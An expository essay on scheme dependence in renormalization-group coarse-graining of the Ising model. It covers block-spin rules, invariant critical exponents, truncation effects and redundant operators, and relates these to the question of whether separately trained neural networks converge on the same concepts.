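# Scheme dependence in physical coarse-graining, and whether learned concepts should converge

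## Background: coarse-graining, schemes and the claim that models converge

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables. Thermodynamics, for example, describes a box of about 10²³ gas molecules by its energy, volume and particle count. Physicists need coarse-graining when a system has too many interacting parts to follow individually, and the renormalization group is their systematic theory of it.

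Two physicists can blur the same magnet in different ways and end up with different equations. Some of the numbers they calculate will agree and others won't. Physicists call a result scheme-dependent if it changes with the method of blurring. A related problem arises in research on neural networks, the systems behind current AI. A trained network also keeps some features of its input and drops others, and researchers disagree about whether separately trained networks keep the same ones.

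### The Ising model and one block-spin step

The standard example in physics is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each point of a square grid has a spin of plus one or minus one. Neighboring spins interact through a coupling K that favors agreement. The probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to exp(K × S), where S is the number of neighboring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. In a real magnet, K is the interaction energy divided by the temperature, so heating the magnet lowers K. At small K the spins are mostly disordered, and at large K nearly all of them point the same way. On an infinite grid, the transition occurs at K = ½ ln(1 + √2), which *Zeroes in the Complex Beta Plane Of 2D Ising Block Spin Boltzmannians* gives as 0.4406868.

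In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff suggested dividing such a grid into blocks and replacing each block by a single spin with the block's dominant value. According to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022), his claim was that this amounts to changing the scale and the parameters of the model, and nothing else. Here is the step on 36 spins, in blocks of two by two:

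```
- +   + -   - -
+ +   + +   - -
                          + + -
+ +   + -   - +    -->    + ? -
+ +   + -   - -           - + +

- +   + +   + -
- -   + -   + +
```

Eight of the nine blocks have a clear majority. The central block has two spins of each sign, so it needs a tiebreaker. We can toss a coin; say it comes up minus. The coarse-graining has now replaced 36 spins with nine, reducing the number of possible arrangements from about 69 billion to 512.

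The full coarse-graining step acts on the probabilities of all arrangements, rather than on a single arrangement. Applying the rule to every arrangement of the original spins, and weighting each by its probability, gives a probability for every arrangement of block spins. One then looks for the couplings that would have produced those probabilities directly on a grid that had block spins from the start. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, write the step as **K′** = R(**K**), where **K** is the full list of couplings before the step and **K′** is the list after it.

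### Flow, fixed points and universality

In one dimension, coarse-graining can be done exactly by hand. Suppose we have a row of spins with coupling K between neighbours. We keep every second spin and sum over the spin between each remaining pair. If the two remaining spins are equal, the sum is 2 cosh 2K; if they are opposite, it is 2. A direct coupling K′ between them gives the same ratio when K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K. Repeating this from K = 1 gives couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. This sequence is a renormalization group flow, the path the couplings take as coarse-graining is repeated. It approaches K = 0, where the spins are independent. This is a trivial example of a fixed point, a set of couplings that coarse-graining leaves unchanged.

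On the square grid, the flow still runs toward zero coupling if it starts below 0.4407, but above that value it runs toward ever stronger coupling and complete order. If it starts at exactly 0.4407, the magnet's critical point, it runs into a third fixed point, where the grid has patches of plus and minus of every size, with smaller patches inside them, and looks statistically the same after each blurring.

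Near that fixed point, a step that shrinks the grid by a factor b multiplies a small displacement of the couplings by b^y, where y depends on the direction of the displacement. Displacements grow along directions with positive y, which are called relevant, and shrink along directions with negative y, which are called irrelevant. With b = 2, ten steps take a displacement of 0.001 to about 1 if y = 1 (by which time it is no longer small) and to about a millionth if y = −1. Temperature and an external magnetic field are relevant directions. The shape of the grid and most additional couplings between spins are irrelevant, so their effects die away.

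The same arithmetic gives the critical exponents. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and ξ the correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins still line up with one another. One step with b = 2 halves ξ, counted in grid spacings, and multiplies t by 2^y. Therefore ξ ∝ t^(−1/y), and the power 1/y is a critical exponent, written ν. As the magnet warms to its critical temperature T_c, its magnetization vanishes in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is a second critical exponent. Wilson turned Kadanoff's picture into a theory, and his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), puts ν near 2/3 and β near 1/3 for three-dimensional magnets. Lev Landau's older theory had predicted 1/2 for both. Landau assumed that only atomic-scale fluctuations matter and that one can average them out once, which fails at a critical point because fluctuations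 there come in all sizes.

At a pressure of 218 atmospheres and a particular critical temperature, the difference between water and steam disappears. Below that point, their densities differ, and the difference shrinks to zero as a power of the distance to the critical temperature, with the same exponent β. A fluid can be treated as an Ising model, with plus for a dense region and minus for a thin one, and the chemistry of water is irrelevant in the technical sense just given. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class and share their critical exponents. In ordinary cases, the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter determine which class a system belongs to.

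The measurements support this fairly well. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists β = 0.324 for the liquid-vapor transition in one experiment and 0.327 for a mixture of two fluids. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists 0.315 ± 0.015 for U₃P₄, a magnetic compound of uranium and phosphorus. Some measurements fit less well, such as the 0.289 for one fluid mixture in the same table, whose stated error is far too small to explain the gap. Still, there is no obvious reason for a magnet and a mixture of two oily liquids to agree to within a few percent.

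Critical temperatures, by contrast, differ from substance to substance and are little guide to the class. Physicists judge predictions accordingly. In *Real Space Renormalization Group Techniques and Applications*, Rodríguez Laguna writes that a precise prediction of the power law counts as a great success even when the predicted temperature is somewhat inaccurate.

### What makes a scheme

The drawing above already contained several decisions, and together they make up a scheme: one particular way of coarse-graining, where other ways were open. (Physicists also use the word for a way of defining a theory's parameters.)

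Block size was one decision. The rule for the block spin was another. Here is what three schemes make of the same 36 spins:

```
majority, 2x2      keep top-left spin, 2x2      majority, 3x3
    + + -                   - + -                    + -
    + - -                   + + -                    + -
    - + +                   - + +
```

The middle scheme, which keeps one spin per block and discards the rest, is called decimation. It disagrees with the majority rule on two of the nine blocks, and one of those disagreements depends on the coin toss used to break a tie. Three-by-three blocks have no ties, since nine is odd. For blocks with an even number of spins, ties can be broken in several ways. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) recounts that in 1974 Nauenberg and Nienhuis divided the tied arrangements evenly between plus and minus, so that flipping every spin in a block flips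 the block spin. They had four such rules to choose from.

van Enter, in *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*, adds block averages, which turn two-valued spins into many-valued ones, and a soft majority rule due to Kadanoff, in which the minority sometimes wins. A dial sets how often. The general case is easy to state. A two-by-two block has 16 arrangements, and a rule has to give each of them a probability of becoming a plus. Akamatsu and Kawashima (2024), in *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps*, describe rules by just such a table of probabilities. So a scheme for the smallest square block already involves sixteen numbers between zero and one, or eight if plus and minus are to be treated alike. Nor does anyone have to use blocks. In his Nobel lecture Wilson averages over fluctuations by wavelength, shortest first.

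Coarse-graining also requires choosing which couplings to keep. On the square grid, a spin has four neighbors. Summing over that spin couples the neighbors to one another, including pairs that were never adjacent, and adds a term involving all four. The next step adds more couplings. Rodríguez Laguna calls Kadanoff's original picture "bucolic" because a block behaves like a single spin only if one allows new interactions. In practice, physicists keep a manageable set of couplings and drop the rest. Unlike the choice of rule, this truncation introduces an error.

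Many results vary with the choice of scheme, but the critical exponents stay the same as long as the scheme is sound and the calculation is accurate. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) reports that the most precise values for the three-dimensional Ising model come from the conformal bootstrap, a method that uses consistency conditions on correlations and involves no blocks.

### Comparing what two models have learned

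AI researchers usually call a trained neural network a model. When a model processes an input, such as a word or a picture, each artificial neuron in a layer is active to some degree. The model's representation of the input is the list of these activity levels at one chosen layer. This list is a vector, often containing thousands of numbers.

Comparing two models' lists entry by entry makes no sense, because the seventeenth neuron of one has no particular relation to the seventeenth neuron of the other. Even within one model the list is partly arbitrary, since we can rotate all the vectors at a layer and build the reverse rotation into the next layer without changing any output. An invertible change like this, which later layers undo, is a change of the representation's gauge.

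Researchers therefore compare the relations between vectors within each model. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives an example in which two models receive the words dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, and a researcher checks which vectors lie close together in each. Cat will probably be near dog in both models, with jellyfish in another direction, but dog may be closer to cat in one model and to wolf in the other. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes the procedure to the magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". It also works across kinds of data, as long as the inputs come in pairs. For example, a researcher can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether photographs that are neighbors in the vision model have captions that are neighbors in the language model.

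*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison between models precise with a table of the inner products between the vectors for every pair of inputs. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the table, but stretching them along one axis does, even though later layers could undo a stretch as easily as a rotation. So this comparison also has a scheme. Someone has to choose the layer, the inputs and the score, and those choices can affect the result.

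### Two hypotheses and a question

The platonic representation hypothesis, from the same paper by Huh and colleagues, is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training goal and kind of data. The argument is that a photograph and its caption both record the same events, so a model that learns enough from either kind of data will learn the structure behind both. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half of his colleagues find this obvious and half find it obviously wrong.

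The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the world rather than from networks. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself. For example, a gear's atoms affect the rest of the gearbox only through the gear's rotation angle. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, should find roughly the same ones.

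Whether models converge on the same concepts affects how hard it is to make an AI system act on human wishes. People care about trees and other people, and hardly ever about the positions of atoms, so making a system act on their wishes requires locating such concepts inside it. If capable models share their concepts with one another and with us, a dictionary that translates one model's concepts into human words should also work for the next model. Otherwise, each model needs its own dictionary. Worse, a researcher who looks for a human concept in a model that uses different concepts may find something that matches it on every example tried but not on other examples.

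The Ising model is a reason to be careful about the claim that models converge, because it has a good low-dimensional description at large scales but there are endless ways to get to one. A reader who commented on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separated two claims. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" says that compact summaries exist and predict well, while the "unique abstraction hypothesis" says that there is only one natural set of them. The success of science supports the first, but the second is the one that would let a human and a machine count on meaning the same thing.

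If coarse-graining is not unique, should two learners that each compress the world end up with the same concepts? The answer depends largely on whether a concept is more like a block spin, which changes with the coarse-graining rule, or more like a critical exponent, which doesn't. One view is that the learners' concepts should converge, because predicting a shared world leaves capable models fewer and fewer ways to represent it. Another is that concepts depend on what a learner measures, needs and can compute, so learners that differ in these respects will form different concepts of the same world. A third is that only invariant structure converges, meaning whatever keeps its value under a stated set of changes of scheme or representation, while the concepts that express it remain a matter of choice.

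## Why some quantities do not depend on the scheme

Critical exponents do not depend on the scheme because changing the scheme amounts to relabeling the couplings, and an exponent is a rate of growth, which is the same under any reasonable set of labels. The proof takes a few lines of calculus, but it requires the complete flow. Physicists usually have only a truncated flow, in which an invariant can appear to depend on the scheme.

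### A change of scheme as a change of coordinates

The proof is easiest if the blurring runs continuously instead of in steps. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the length over which we have blurred the system so far. A theory with one coupling g then flows according to

dg/dℓ = β(g),

and physicists call β the beta function. A fixed point g* is a place where β is zero. Close to it, β(g) is roughly y(g − g*), where y is the slope of β at that point, so a small displacement grows or shrinks as e^(yℓ). Blurring by a further factor b adds ln b to ℓ and multiplies the displacement by b^y. The slope is therefore the same y that governed the block-spin steps, and when it belongs to temperature, 1/y is the exponent ν.

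Suppose a second physicist works in another scheme, and her coupling h is a smooth function of the first one, h = G(g). By the chain rule her flow is dh/dℓ = G′(g) β(g), where the prime now means a derivative. That is zero wherever β is zero, so she finds a fixed point too, at h = G(g*), which will usually be a different number from g*. To get the slope she differentiates with respect to h, which means differentiating with respect to g and dividing by G′(g):

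slope = β′(g) + [G″(g) / G′(g)] β(g).

At the fixed point, β(g) is zero, so the last term drops out and both physicists get β′(g*). *Advanced Field-Theoretical Methods in Stochastic Dynamics and Theory of Developed Turbulence* (Hnatič, Honkonen and Lučivjanský, 2016) gives this derivation for the exponent ω, which measures how quickly a theory approaches its fixed point.

The flow β(g) = g − g² has a fixed point at g = 1, where its slope 1 − 2g equals −1. If we change the coupling to h = G(g) = g + ag², with a > 0, the fixed point moves to h = 1 + a. The new flow is (1 + 2ag)(g − g²), whose derivative with respect to g at g = 1 is −(1 + 2a). Dividing by G′(1) = 1 + 2a gives the slope with respect to h, which is again −1 for any a.

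With many couplings, the slope becomes a matrix M. Its entries are the derivatives of each beta function with respect to each coupling at the fixed point, and its eigenvalues are the y's of the different directions. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new couplings with respect to the old ones, the matrix in the new scheme is JMJ⁻¹, which is similar to M and so has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvectors differ, so the direction that corresponds to temperature is a different mixture of couplings in each scheme. The same argument applies to block-spin steps, with b^y in place of y.

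"Reasonable" labels must meet two conditions. First, the new couplings must be smooth functions of the old ones, and the old ones smooth functions of the new. Labeling theories near the fixed point by the cube of the displacement violates this condition, even though each theory still has exactly one label. If the displacement shrinks as e^(−ℓ), its cube shrinks as e^(−3ℓ), so the slope changes from −1 to −3. The proof fails in this case because it divides by the derivative of the cube, which is zero at the fixed point. Second, the relabeling must be the same at every scale. If G changes with ℓ, the chain rule produces an extra term that need not vanish at the fixed point.

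Sumi, Souma and colleagues showed in *Scheme Dependence of the Wilsonian Effective Action and Sharp Cutoff Limit* that a large family of the schemes physicists use meets these conditions. They replace the spins with a field, meaning a number at every point of space, and average over its fluctuations by wavelength, as Wilson did. A cutoff function sets how abruptly the averaging stops at a given wavelength. They found that changing this function has the same effect as applying one fixed transformation to the whole space of theories, which moves the fixed point but leaves the exponents unchanged. They assume that the transformation is well defined, and their only support for this is that its expansion is finite at every order.

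Physicists can check scheme independence exactly in the one-dimensional Ising chain. In 1974 Nelson and Fisher constructed a continuous range of renormalization groups for such chains in closed form, and all of them gave the same critical behavior. Block-spin rules on a square grid aren't guaranteed to agree in this way, so physicists test them numerically.

A physicist can treat the slope at a fixed point as a prediction without attaching physical meaning to the fixed point's position. *The twisted Polyakov loop coupling* (2013) does this for a gauge theory, the type of theory that describes quarks and gluons, simulated on a grid. The coupling at the fixed point depends on the scheme, and the physical result is the size of the slope, 0.57 with a statistical error of roughly 0.3. A larger step between scales gave 0.31, with an error of about 0.2. The two values agree within their errors,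 but the errors are wide enough to hide a sizable difference.

### What truncation does to an invariant

Calculations usually produce the beta function as a power series in the coupling, one term at a time. In the example above, the second physicist would want her flow in terms of h alone. Solving h = g + ag² for g and substituting gives

dh/dℓ = h + (a − 1)h² − 2a²h³ + …

The original flow had two terms, but this one never ends. Cutting it off at successive orders gives the following fixed points and slopes for two choices of a:

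| Terms kept | Fixed point, a = 0.1 | Slope, a = 0.1 | Fixed point, a = 0.5 | Slope, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to h² | 1.111 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| up to h³ | 1.085 | −1.02 | 1 | −1.5 |
| up to h⁴ | 1.106 | −0.98 | no positive one | none |
| up to h⁵ | 1.098 | −1.01 | 0.86 | −2.5 |
| all | 1.1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |

The slope does not depend on the scheme, though someone who compared the two schemes at third order would get −1.02 and −1.5 and might well conclude that it does.

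Adding terms improves the result when a = 0.1 but worsens it when a = 0.5, because the series for g in powers of h converges only while h is below 1/(4a). That limit is 2.5 for a = 0.1, well above the fixed point at 1.1, but only 0.5 for a = 0.5, where the fixed point is at 1.5. Both schemes are valid coordinates, but only the one with a = 0.1 is useful for a power series calculation.

Hnatič and colleagues explain where the proof fails. The unwanted term in the slope is multiplied by β, which vanishes at the fixed point only because its own terms cancel. Cutting off the series at some power of the coupling keeps one of these terms but drops the one that would cancel it. They conclude that the exponents depend heavily on the scheme at any finite order.

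They also give a remedy for the many theories in which the linear term of the flow carries a small factor ε, often four minus the number of spatial dimensions. If we expand the result in ε and keep only the powers that the calculation fully determines, the scheme dependence disappears order by order. For example, if the flow is εg − g², the exact slope is −ε. The third-order truncation in the new scheme gives −ε − 2a²ε³ plus higher powers, so a appears only from the third power of ε onward. But ε equals 1 for a three-dimensional magnet, so the discarded powers needn't be small. Hnatič and colleagues acknowledge that going beyond the strict expansion requires further arguments.

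The missing entry in the table has a counterpart in particle physics. Physicists have long studied the Banks-Zaks fixed point, a nontrivial fixed point in the theory of quarks and gluons. Yet *Scheme and gauge dependence of QCD fixed points at five loops* (2023) notes that in one standard scheme the flow truncated at fifth order has no such point, and it uses ratios of polynomials in place of the truncated series. *Ultraviolet Fixed Point and Generalized Flow Equation of Quantum Gravity* counts the existence of a fixed point among the universal features, along with the exponents. If a fixed point vanishes in one truncated scheme but not in another, the disagreement is therefore mostly evidence about the truncation rather than about nature.

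*Data Field Theory* (2026) states the strict form of the rule, which is that the coefficients of the beta function are not universal and only exponents computed to all orders are independent of the scheme. Outside a few solvable models, nobody has computed the exponents to all orders. *Flow Equation of Quantum Einstein Gravity in a Higher-Derivative Truncation* proposes using the remaining scheme dependence to judge how good an approximation is. If two schemes should agree but don't, the gap between their results gives a rough idea of the error.

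The converse is much less safe to assume, as the first row of the table suggests. At second order the slope is −1 for every value of a below 1, which happens to be correct, but schemes can also agree on a wrong number.

### A calculation that agrees first and disagrees later

Ball, Haagensen and colleagues (1994) encountered this in a realistic case in *Scheme Independence and the Exact Renormalization Group*. They computed exponents for a three-dimensional field with a symmetry between plus and minus, which is in the Ising universality class. Their truncation sorts interactions by how many spatial derivatives they contain. At leading order, the interactions depend only on the field's value at each point. The next order adds terms with two derivatives.

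At leading order, the cutoff function drops out. A change of units leaves one equation with no free parameters, which gives ν = 0.649 and ω = 0.66. The exponent η, which describes how correlations fall off with distance at the critical point, is zero by assumption. At the next order, two numbers, A and B, still depend on the shape of the cutoff. Both are positive and roughly of order one for well-behaved cutoffs. With A held at 0.8, raising B from 0.25 to 0.75 triples η from 0.019 to 0.056, lowers ν from 0.637 to 0.616 and raises ω from 0.70 to 0.85. Other methods at the time gave η between 0.030 and 0.040, ν of about 0.63 and ω between 0.75 and 0.85.

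Every cutoff gives the same ν at leading order, but that value is about 3 percent too high, and every next-order value listed here is closer. Other forms of the same theory give different values. Ball and colleagues used Polchinski's version of the flow equation, and they quote 0.690 and 0.660 for two other versions, which are equivalent to it when exact and are truncated at the same order here. The cutoffs agreed because they were all used in the same equation, which left out the same terms for each of them.

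The truncation preserves an exact relation between η and the eigenvalue λ_H, which describes the response to a magnetic field. In three dimensions, the relation is λ_H = 5/2 − η/2. Ball and colleagues proved that their truncated equations satisfy it at both orders, for any cutoff. Both exponents therefore vary with the scheme while still satisfying the relation. *Approximate solutions in scalar and fermionic theories* describes a similar, almost linear drift of η with a cutoff parameter and attributes it to truncation.

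### The principle of minimal sensitivity

The true exponents cannot depend on a parameter like B, but the approximate ones do. A common way to choose B is the principle of minimal sensitivity. A graph of the exact exponent against B would be a horizontal line, while the approximate exponent gives a curve, so the principle takes the exponent from the point where the curve is flattest (a maximum, a minimum or a level inflection).

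This works perfectly in the one-coupling example. The third-order slope, plotted against a, has its maximum at a = 0, where it is exactly −1. But the example favors the method, because in the a = 0 scheme the flow has only two terms, so truncating it at third order loses nothing.

Ball and colleagues found a preferred value for A but not for B. With B fixed, successive corrections to η were smallest near A = 0.8, and the curve of η against A had an inflection point there, so they chose that value. The curve of η against B is almost straight, so no value of B stood out as the one where η changes least. In the end they tried choosing B so that η matched the accepted value of 0.035, which gave ν = 0.627 and ω = 0.76. Both are consistent with other methods, but with B chosen this way the calculation no longer predicts η.

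A flat place can also be misleading. Liao, Polonyi and Strickland (1999), in *Optimization of Renormalization Group Flow*, studied the same three-dimensional theory with three families of cutoff function, each with an adjustable smoothness, and kept only a limited number of powers of the field. The exponent ν varied by 2 to 5 percent with the smoothness. Keeping more powers also produced more fixed points that do not exist in the full theory. They identified the real one by checking that its couplings hardly changed as they added terms.

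They then looked for the smoothness at which ν converged fastest as the number of terms grew. For one family, this was also where the curve of ν had its extremum, so minimal sensitivity would have led to the same choice. The best cutoffs from the three families had nearly the same shape. Despite this agreement, the tuned calculation gave ν as about 0.65, while the best value at the time was 0.631.

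Minimal sensitivity only detects errors that vary from scheme to scheme. If every scheme in the family omits the same physics, the resulting error is the same everywhere, and the curve can be flat at the wrong value. The leading-order calculation by Ball and colleagues is the extreme case, since it has no sensitivity to the cutoff but its ν is still 3 percent off. The curve may also have no flat place or several, and two exponents may be flat at different parameter values. The principle is a sensible but unproven way to choose a scheme when one has to.

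### Redundant operators

Some eigenvalues change with the scheme even in an exact calculation. An operator is the term in a theory that a coupling multiplies, and some operators only rename the variables. For example, a single fluctuating quantity x might have a probability proportional to exp(−Zx²/2 − λx⁴). If we measure it in different units, X = x√Z, the probability becomes proportional to exp(−X²/2 − (λ/Z²)X⁴). Only the combination λ/Z² affects anything beyond the choice of units, so physicists call it essential and call the coupling Z redundant, or inessential.

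Suppose this quantity is part of a larger theory that we coarse-grain in steps with b = 2. After each step we can change the units of x so that the difference between Z and 1 halves, which gives Z an eigenvalue y = −1 and makes it irrelevant. Or we can change them so that the difference doubles, which gives y = 1 and makes Z relevant. No experiment could tell these two schemes apart. Franz Wegner showed in 1974 that, in general, the eigenvalue of a redundant operator can take any value, depending on how one sets up the renormalization group.

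This does not contradict the coordinate argument, in which two physicists described the same step with different labels. Here the step itself differs, because each scheme adds its own change of units at every stage. These changes of units do not affect the essential combination λ/Z², so its exponent is the same in every scheme.

Dietz and Morris (2013), in *Redundant operators in the exact renormalisation group*, require a redundant operator to meet two conditions. A change of variables must be able to produce it, and it must be an eigenoperator, meaning that it grows or shrinks at a single rate. People sometimes forget the second condition. If a change of variables produces a mixture of two eigenoperators that grow at different rates, the proportions of the mixture change along the flow, so we can remove it at one scale but cannot permanently drop a coupling.

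Their worked example adds the same constant to the field everywhere. In the simplest approximation in three dimensions, the corresponding eigenvalue is 1/2, which looks relevant because it is positive. Ball and colleagues also find an eigenvalue of this kind, as a third relevant one beside those for temperature and magnetic field. If it were physical, an experimenter would have to adjust three quantities to bring a fluid to its critical point, but adjusting temperature and pressure is enough.

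Physicists often discard redundant operators. One reason, given in *Exact critical exponents for vector operators in the 3d Ising model* (2018), is that these operators have short-ranged correlations, so no exponent can be measured for them at long distance. One can still calculate an eigenvalue from the flow, and for the operator studied in that paper, redundancy makes an exact calculation possible.

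Missing a redundancy can lead to serious mistakes. Fortin, Grinstein and Stergiou (2012), in *Scale without Conformal Invariance at Three Loops*, found a theory whose couplings moved around a closed loop instead of resting at a fixed point. They took it for a new kind of theory, one that looks the same at every scale but lacks conformal invariance, the larger symmetry that usually accompanies this property. They withdrew the claim in an erratum. The theory is conformally invariant. Moving around the loop only rotates the fields into one another, and the loop appears only under a particular convention for how the fields change with scale.

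Dietz and Morris describe a more drastic case in quantum gravity. An approximation had produced lines of fixed points, each with a continuous range of eigenvalues. They showed that all the corresponding eigenoperators were redundant. When they treated theories that differ only by a change of variables as the same, the entire space of theories shrank to a single point with no physical content.

Baldazzi, Ben Alì Zinati and Falls (2022), in *Essential renormalisation group*, avoid this problem with a scheme they first proposed in 2021. The scheme keeps all inessential couplings at fixed values by continually redefining the field during coarse-graining, nonlinearly if necessary, and computes the flow of the essential couplings only. For example, a theory may contain a term z(φ)(∂φ)²/2, in which the weight given to spatial variation depends on the field φ through some function z. Switching to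 a new field whose derivative with respect to φ is √z turns this into the standard term and eliminates z, which then has no separate flow to compute and no eigenvalues that could be mistaken for physics.

In the three-dimensional Ising class, at the order where Ball and colleagues found their ambiguity, this scheme eliminates every two-derivative term except the standard one. The resulting exponents agree well with earlier calculations at the same order. The scheme still requires truncation, because there are infinitely many essential couplings. Baldazzi and colleagues suggest that one could also tune the inessential couplings by minimal sensitivity instead of fixing them.

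### Universal and non-universal quantities

Physicists call a quantity universal if it is the same for every system in a universality class. Some non-universal quantities depend on the system, such as the critical temperature of a magnet. Every exact scheme must reproduce this temperature, but it differs from one magnet to another. Similarly, the critical coupling of the Ising model is 0.4407 on a square grid and ¼ ln 3, or 0.2747, on a triangular one. Other non-universal quantities depend on the scheme, such as the location of a fixed point, which all systems in the class share as long as the scheme stays the same.

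Amplitudes are the factors in front of the power laws. Near the critical temperature, the correlation length is A₊|t|^(−ν) above that temperature and A₋|t|^(−ν) below it, where t is the distance from the critical temperature. Near the fixed point, only the displacement along the relevant direction matters, and it equals ct, where the constant c varies from one substance to another. Both amplitudes therefore contain the same factor c^(−ν) and the same unit of length, which cancel in the ratio A₊/A₋. The same reasoning applies to the whole scaling function that relates magnetization to temperature and magnetic field near the critical point. With suitable units for each substance, all the substances in a class follow one curve.

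For exact calculations, the quantities sort as follows:

| Quantity | Universal? | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical exponents | yes | only a change of universality class |
| Ratios of amplitudes | yes | only a change of universality class |
| Scaling functions, in normalized units | yes | only a change of universality class |
| Critical temperature | no | the substance, or the grid in a model |
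| A single amplitude | no | the substance and the units |
| Location of the fixed point | no | the scheme |
| Eigenvalues of redundant operators | no | the scheme |

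## Which coarse-graining rules work: tests on the Ising model

The proof that exponents do not depend on the scheme compares two descriptions of the same fixed point, so it does not cover rules that never reach that point. Some natural rules never do, including decimation, which keeps one spin per block. The majority rule seems to reach it on the square grid, although nobody has proved this.

### Majority rule against decimation

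Akamatsu and Kawashima tested rules for coarse-graining two-by-two blocks on simulated magnets at the critical point. Their square grids had 256, 512, 1024, 2048 or 4096 spins on a side, with 1,600 sample arrangements for each size. They coarse-grained every sample repeatedly and compared the results at a fixed final size. For example, a grid with 256 spins on a side can be simulated directly or produced in four steps from a grid with 4096 on a side. If a rule leads to the critical fixed point, grids of the same final size should look more alike as the number of steps grows.

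The comparison used correlations, meaning the average product of two spins a distance r apart. On an infinite critical grid in two dimensions, this average falls off as r^(−η), with η = 1/4. Akamatsu and Kawashima call a rule faithful if the correlations of both the spins and the local energies converge to nonzero limits that fall off with the right exponents.

Decimation fails because it leaves the kept spins as they were and only changes the unit of distance. Two spins that are r apart on the new grid were 2r apart on the old one, so in a critical magnet their correlation is 2^(−1/4), or 0.84, times the old correlation at distance r. Each further step multiplies the correlation at a given distance by 0.84 again. After four steps it has halved, and in the limit it is zero, so the spins become independent even though each step is exact.

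Under the majority rule, the spin correlations after different numbers of steps were nearly identical. The energy correlations fell at first and then appeared to converge. Both rules gave the correct exponent for the spins. Decimation lowers the whole spin correlation curve but doesn't change its slope, which determines the exponent. Only the majority rule approached the correct exponent for the energies, and it did so slowly.

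Akamatsu and Kawashima then gave the four spins in a block unequal votes, with a coin toss for ties:

| Votes of the four spins | Critical correlations |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (majority rule) | kept |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | kept |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | kept |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | lost |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | lost |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (decimation) | lost |

In the fifth row, the first spin's vote outweighs the other three combined, so the rule always copies the first spin, which is decimation. In these tests, a rule preserved the correlations only if the three smaller votes added up to more than the largest one. This doesn't carry over to larger blocks. With four-by-four blocks, a rule that narrowly met the corresponding condition still lost the correlations.

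They also used the same six sets of weights as probabilities. With equal weights, for example, a block of three pluses and one minus becomes plus three times out of four. All six rules failed, including the one with equal weights, because the average block spin for given old spins is now a linear average of those spins. The random draws in different blocks are independent, so the correlation between two block spins is an average of the correlations between old spins about 2r apart. This is the same calculation as for decimation, with the same loss at each step. It also explains the fourth row of the table, because tossing a coin when two spins disagree gives an average block spin of (s₁ + s₂)/2.

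Multiplying the spins by 2^(1/8), about 1.09, after each step would fix a linear rule. Physicists who work with fields do this routinely. But the spins are then no longer plus or minus one, and the factor depends on η, one of the exponents physicists want to find.

The majority rule amplifies the spins automatically. If four independent spins are each plus with probability 0.6, the average spin is 0.2. A linear rule gives an average block spin of 0.2, while the majority rule gives 0.296. Spins at the critical point are strongly correlated, so the gain is smaller there. Akamatsu and Kawashima argue from the typical magnetization of a block that the gain scales with block size by exactly the power needed to offset the loss. They add that physicists seem to have taken the faithfulness of the majority rule for granted.

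The faithful rules did not all converge to the same correlations, as expected, because the location of a fixed point depends on the scheme. A more worrying possibility, conjectured in the same paper, is that some rules reach a nontrivial fixed point but still give wrong exponents.

### Tuning the rule in three dimensions

A rule can also head for the right fixed point too slowly to be of much use. Ron, Brandt and Swendsen (2017), in *The surprising convergence of the Monte Carlo renormalization group*, simulated the three-dimensional Ising model on cubic grids of up to 256 spins on a side and replaced each two-by-two-by-two cube with a block spin. They never had to compute the new couplings. Correlations between old spins and block spins, which a simulation can measure, determine how the new couplings respond to changes in the old ones. This gives the matrix whose eigenvalues yield the exponents.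 The thermal eigenvalue y, which equals 1/ν, came out as follows with 30 kinds of coupling in the matrix:

| Step | Majority rule | Tuned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.422 | 1.593 |
| 2 | 1.507 | 1.592 |
| 3 | 1.550 | 1.591 |
| 4 | 1.572 | 1.591 |
| 5 | 1.579 | 1.591 |

In two dimensions the majority rule gives settled exponents by the second step. Here it is still climbing at the fifth.

The tuned rule is a soft majority rule. A block whose spins sum to M becomes plus with probability e^(wM)/(e^(wM) + e^(−wM)), where w is adjustable. With w = 0.4314, a cube of five pluses and three minuses becomes plus about 85 percent of the time. The rule relies on chance, but the earlier objection does not apply to it because the average block spin, tanh(wM), is not linear in the old spins.

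Ron and colleagues chose w to make the eigenvalue nearly constant after the first step, so the steadiness of the last column is less impressive than it looks. The couplings were still changing. On grids of 32 spins on a side, the average product of neighboring spins was 0.336 before any coarse-graining and 0.282, 0.268 and 0.262 after one, two and three steps. At the fixed point these numbers would be equal. Away from it, the slope of the flow does depend on the scheme, so tuning w presumably works by making one error cancel another.

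That would explain why a single w does not work for every exponent. The magnetic eigenvalue needed w = 0.555. The second thermal eigenvalue, which governs how fast the leading corrections decay, was still drifting at w = 0.4314. Ron and colleagues estimated this eigenvalue at −0.75 ± 0.05, while simulations published by Martin Hasenbusch in 2010 gave −0.832.

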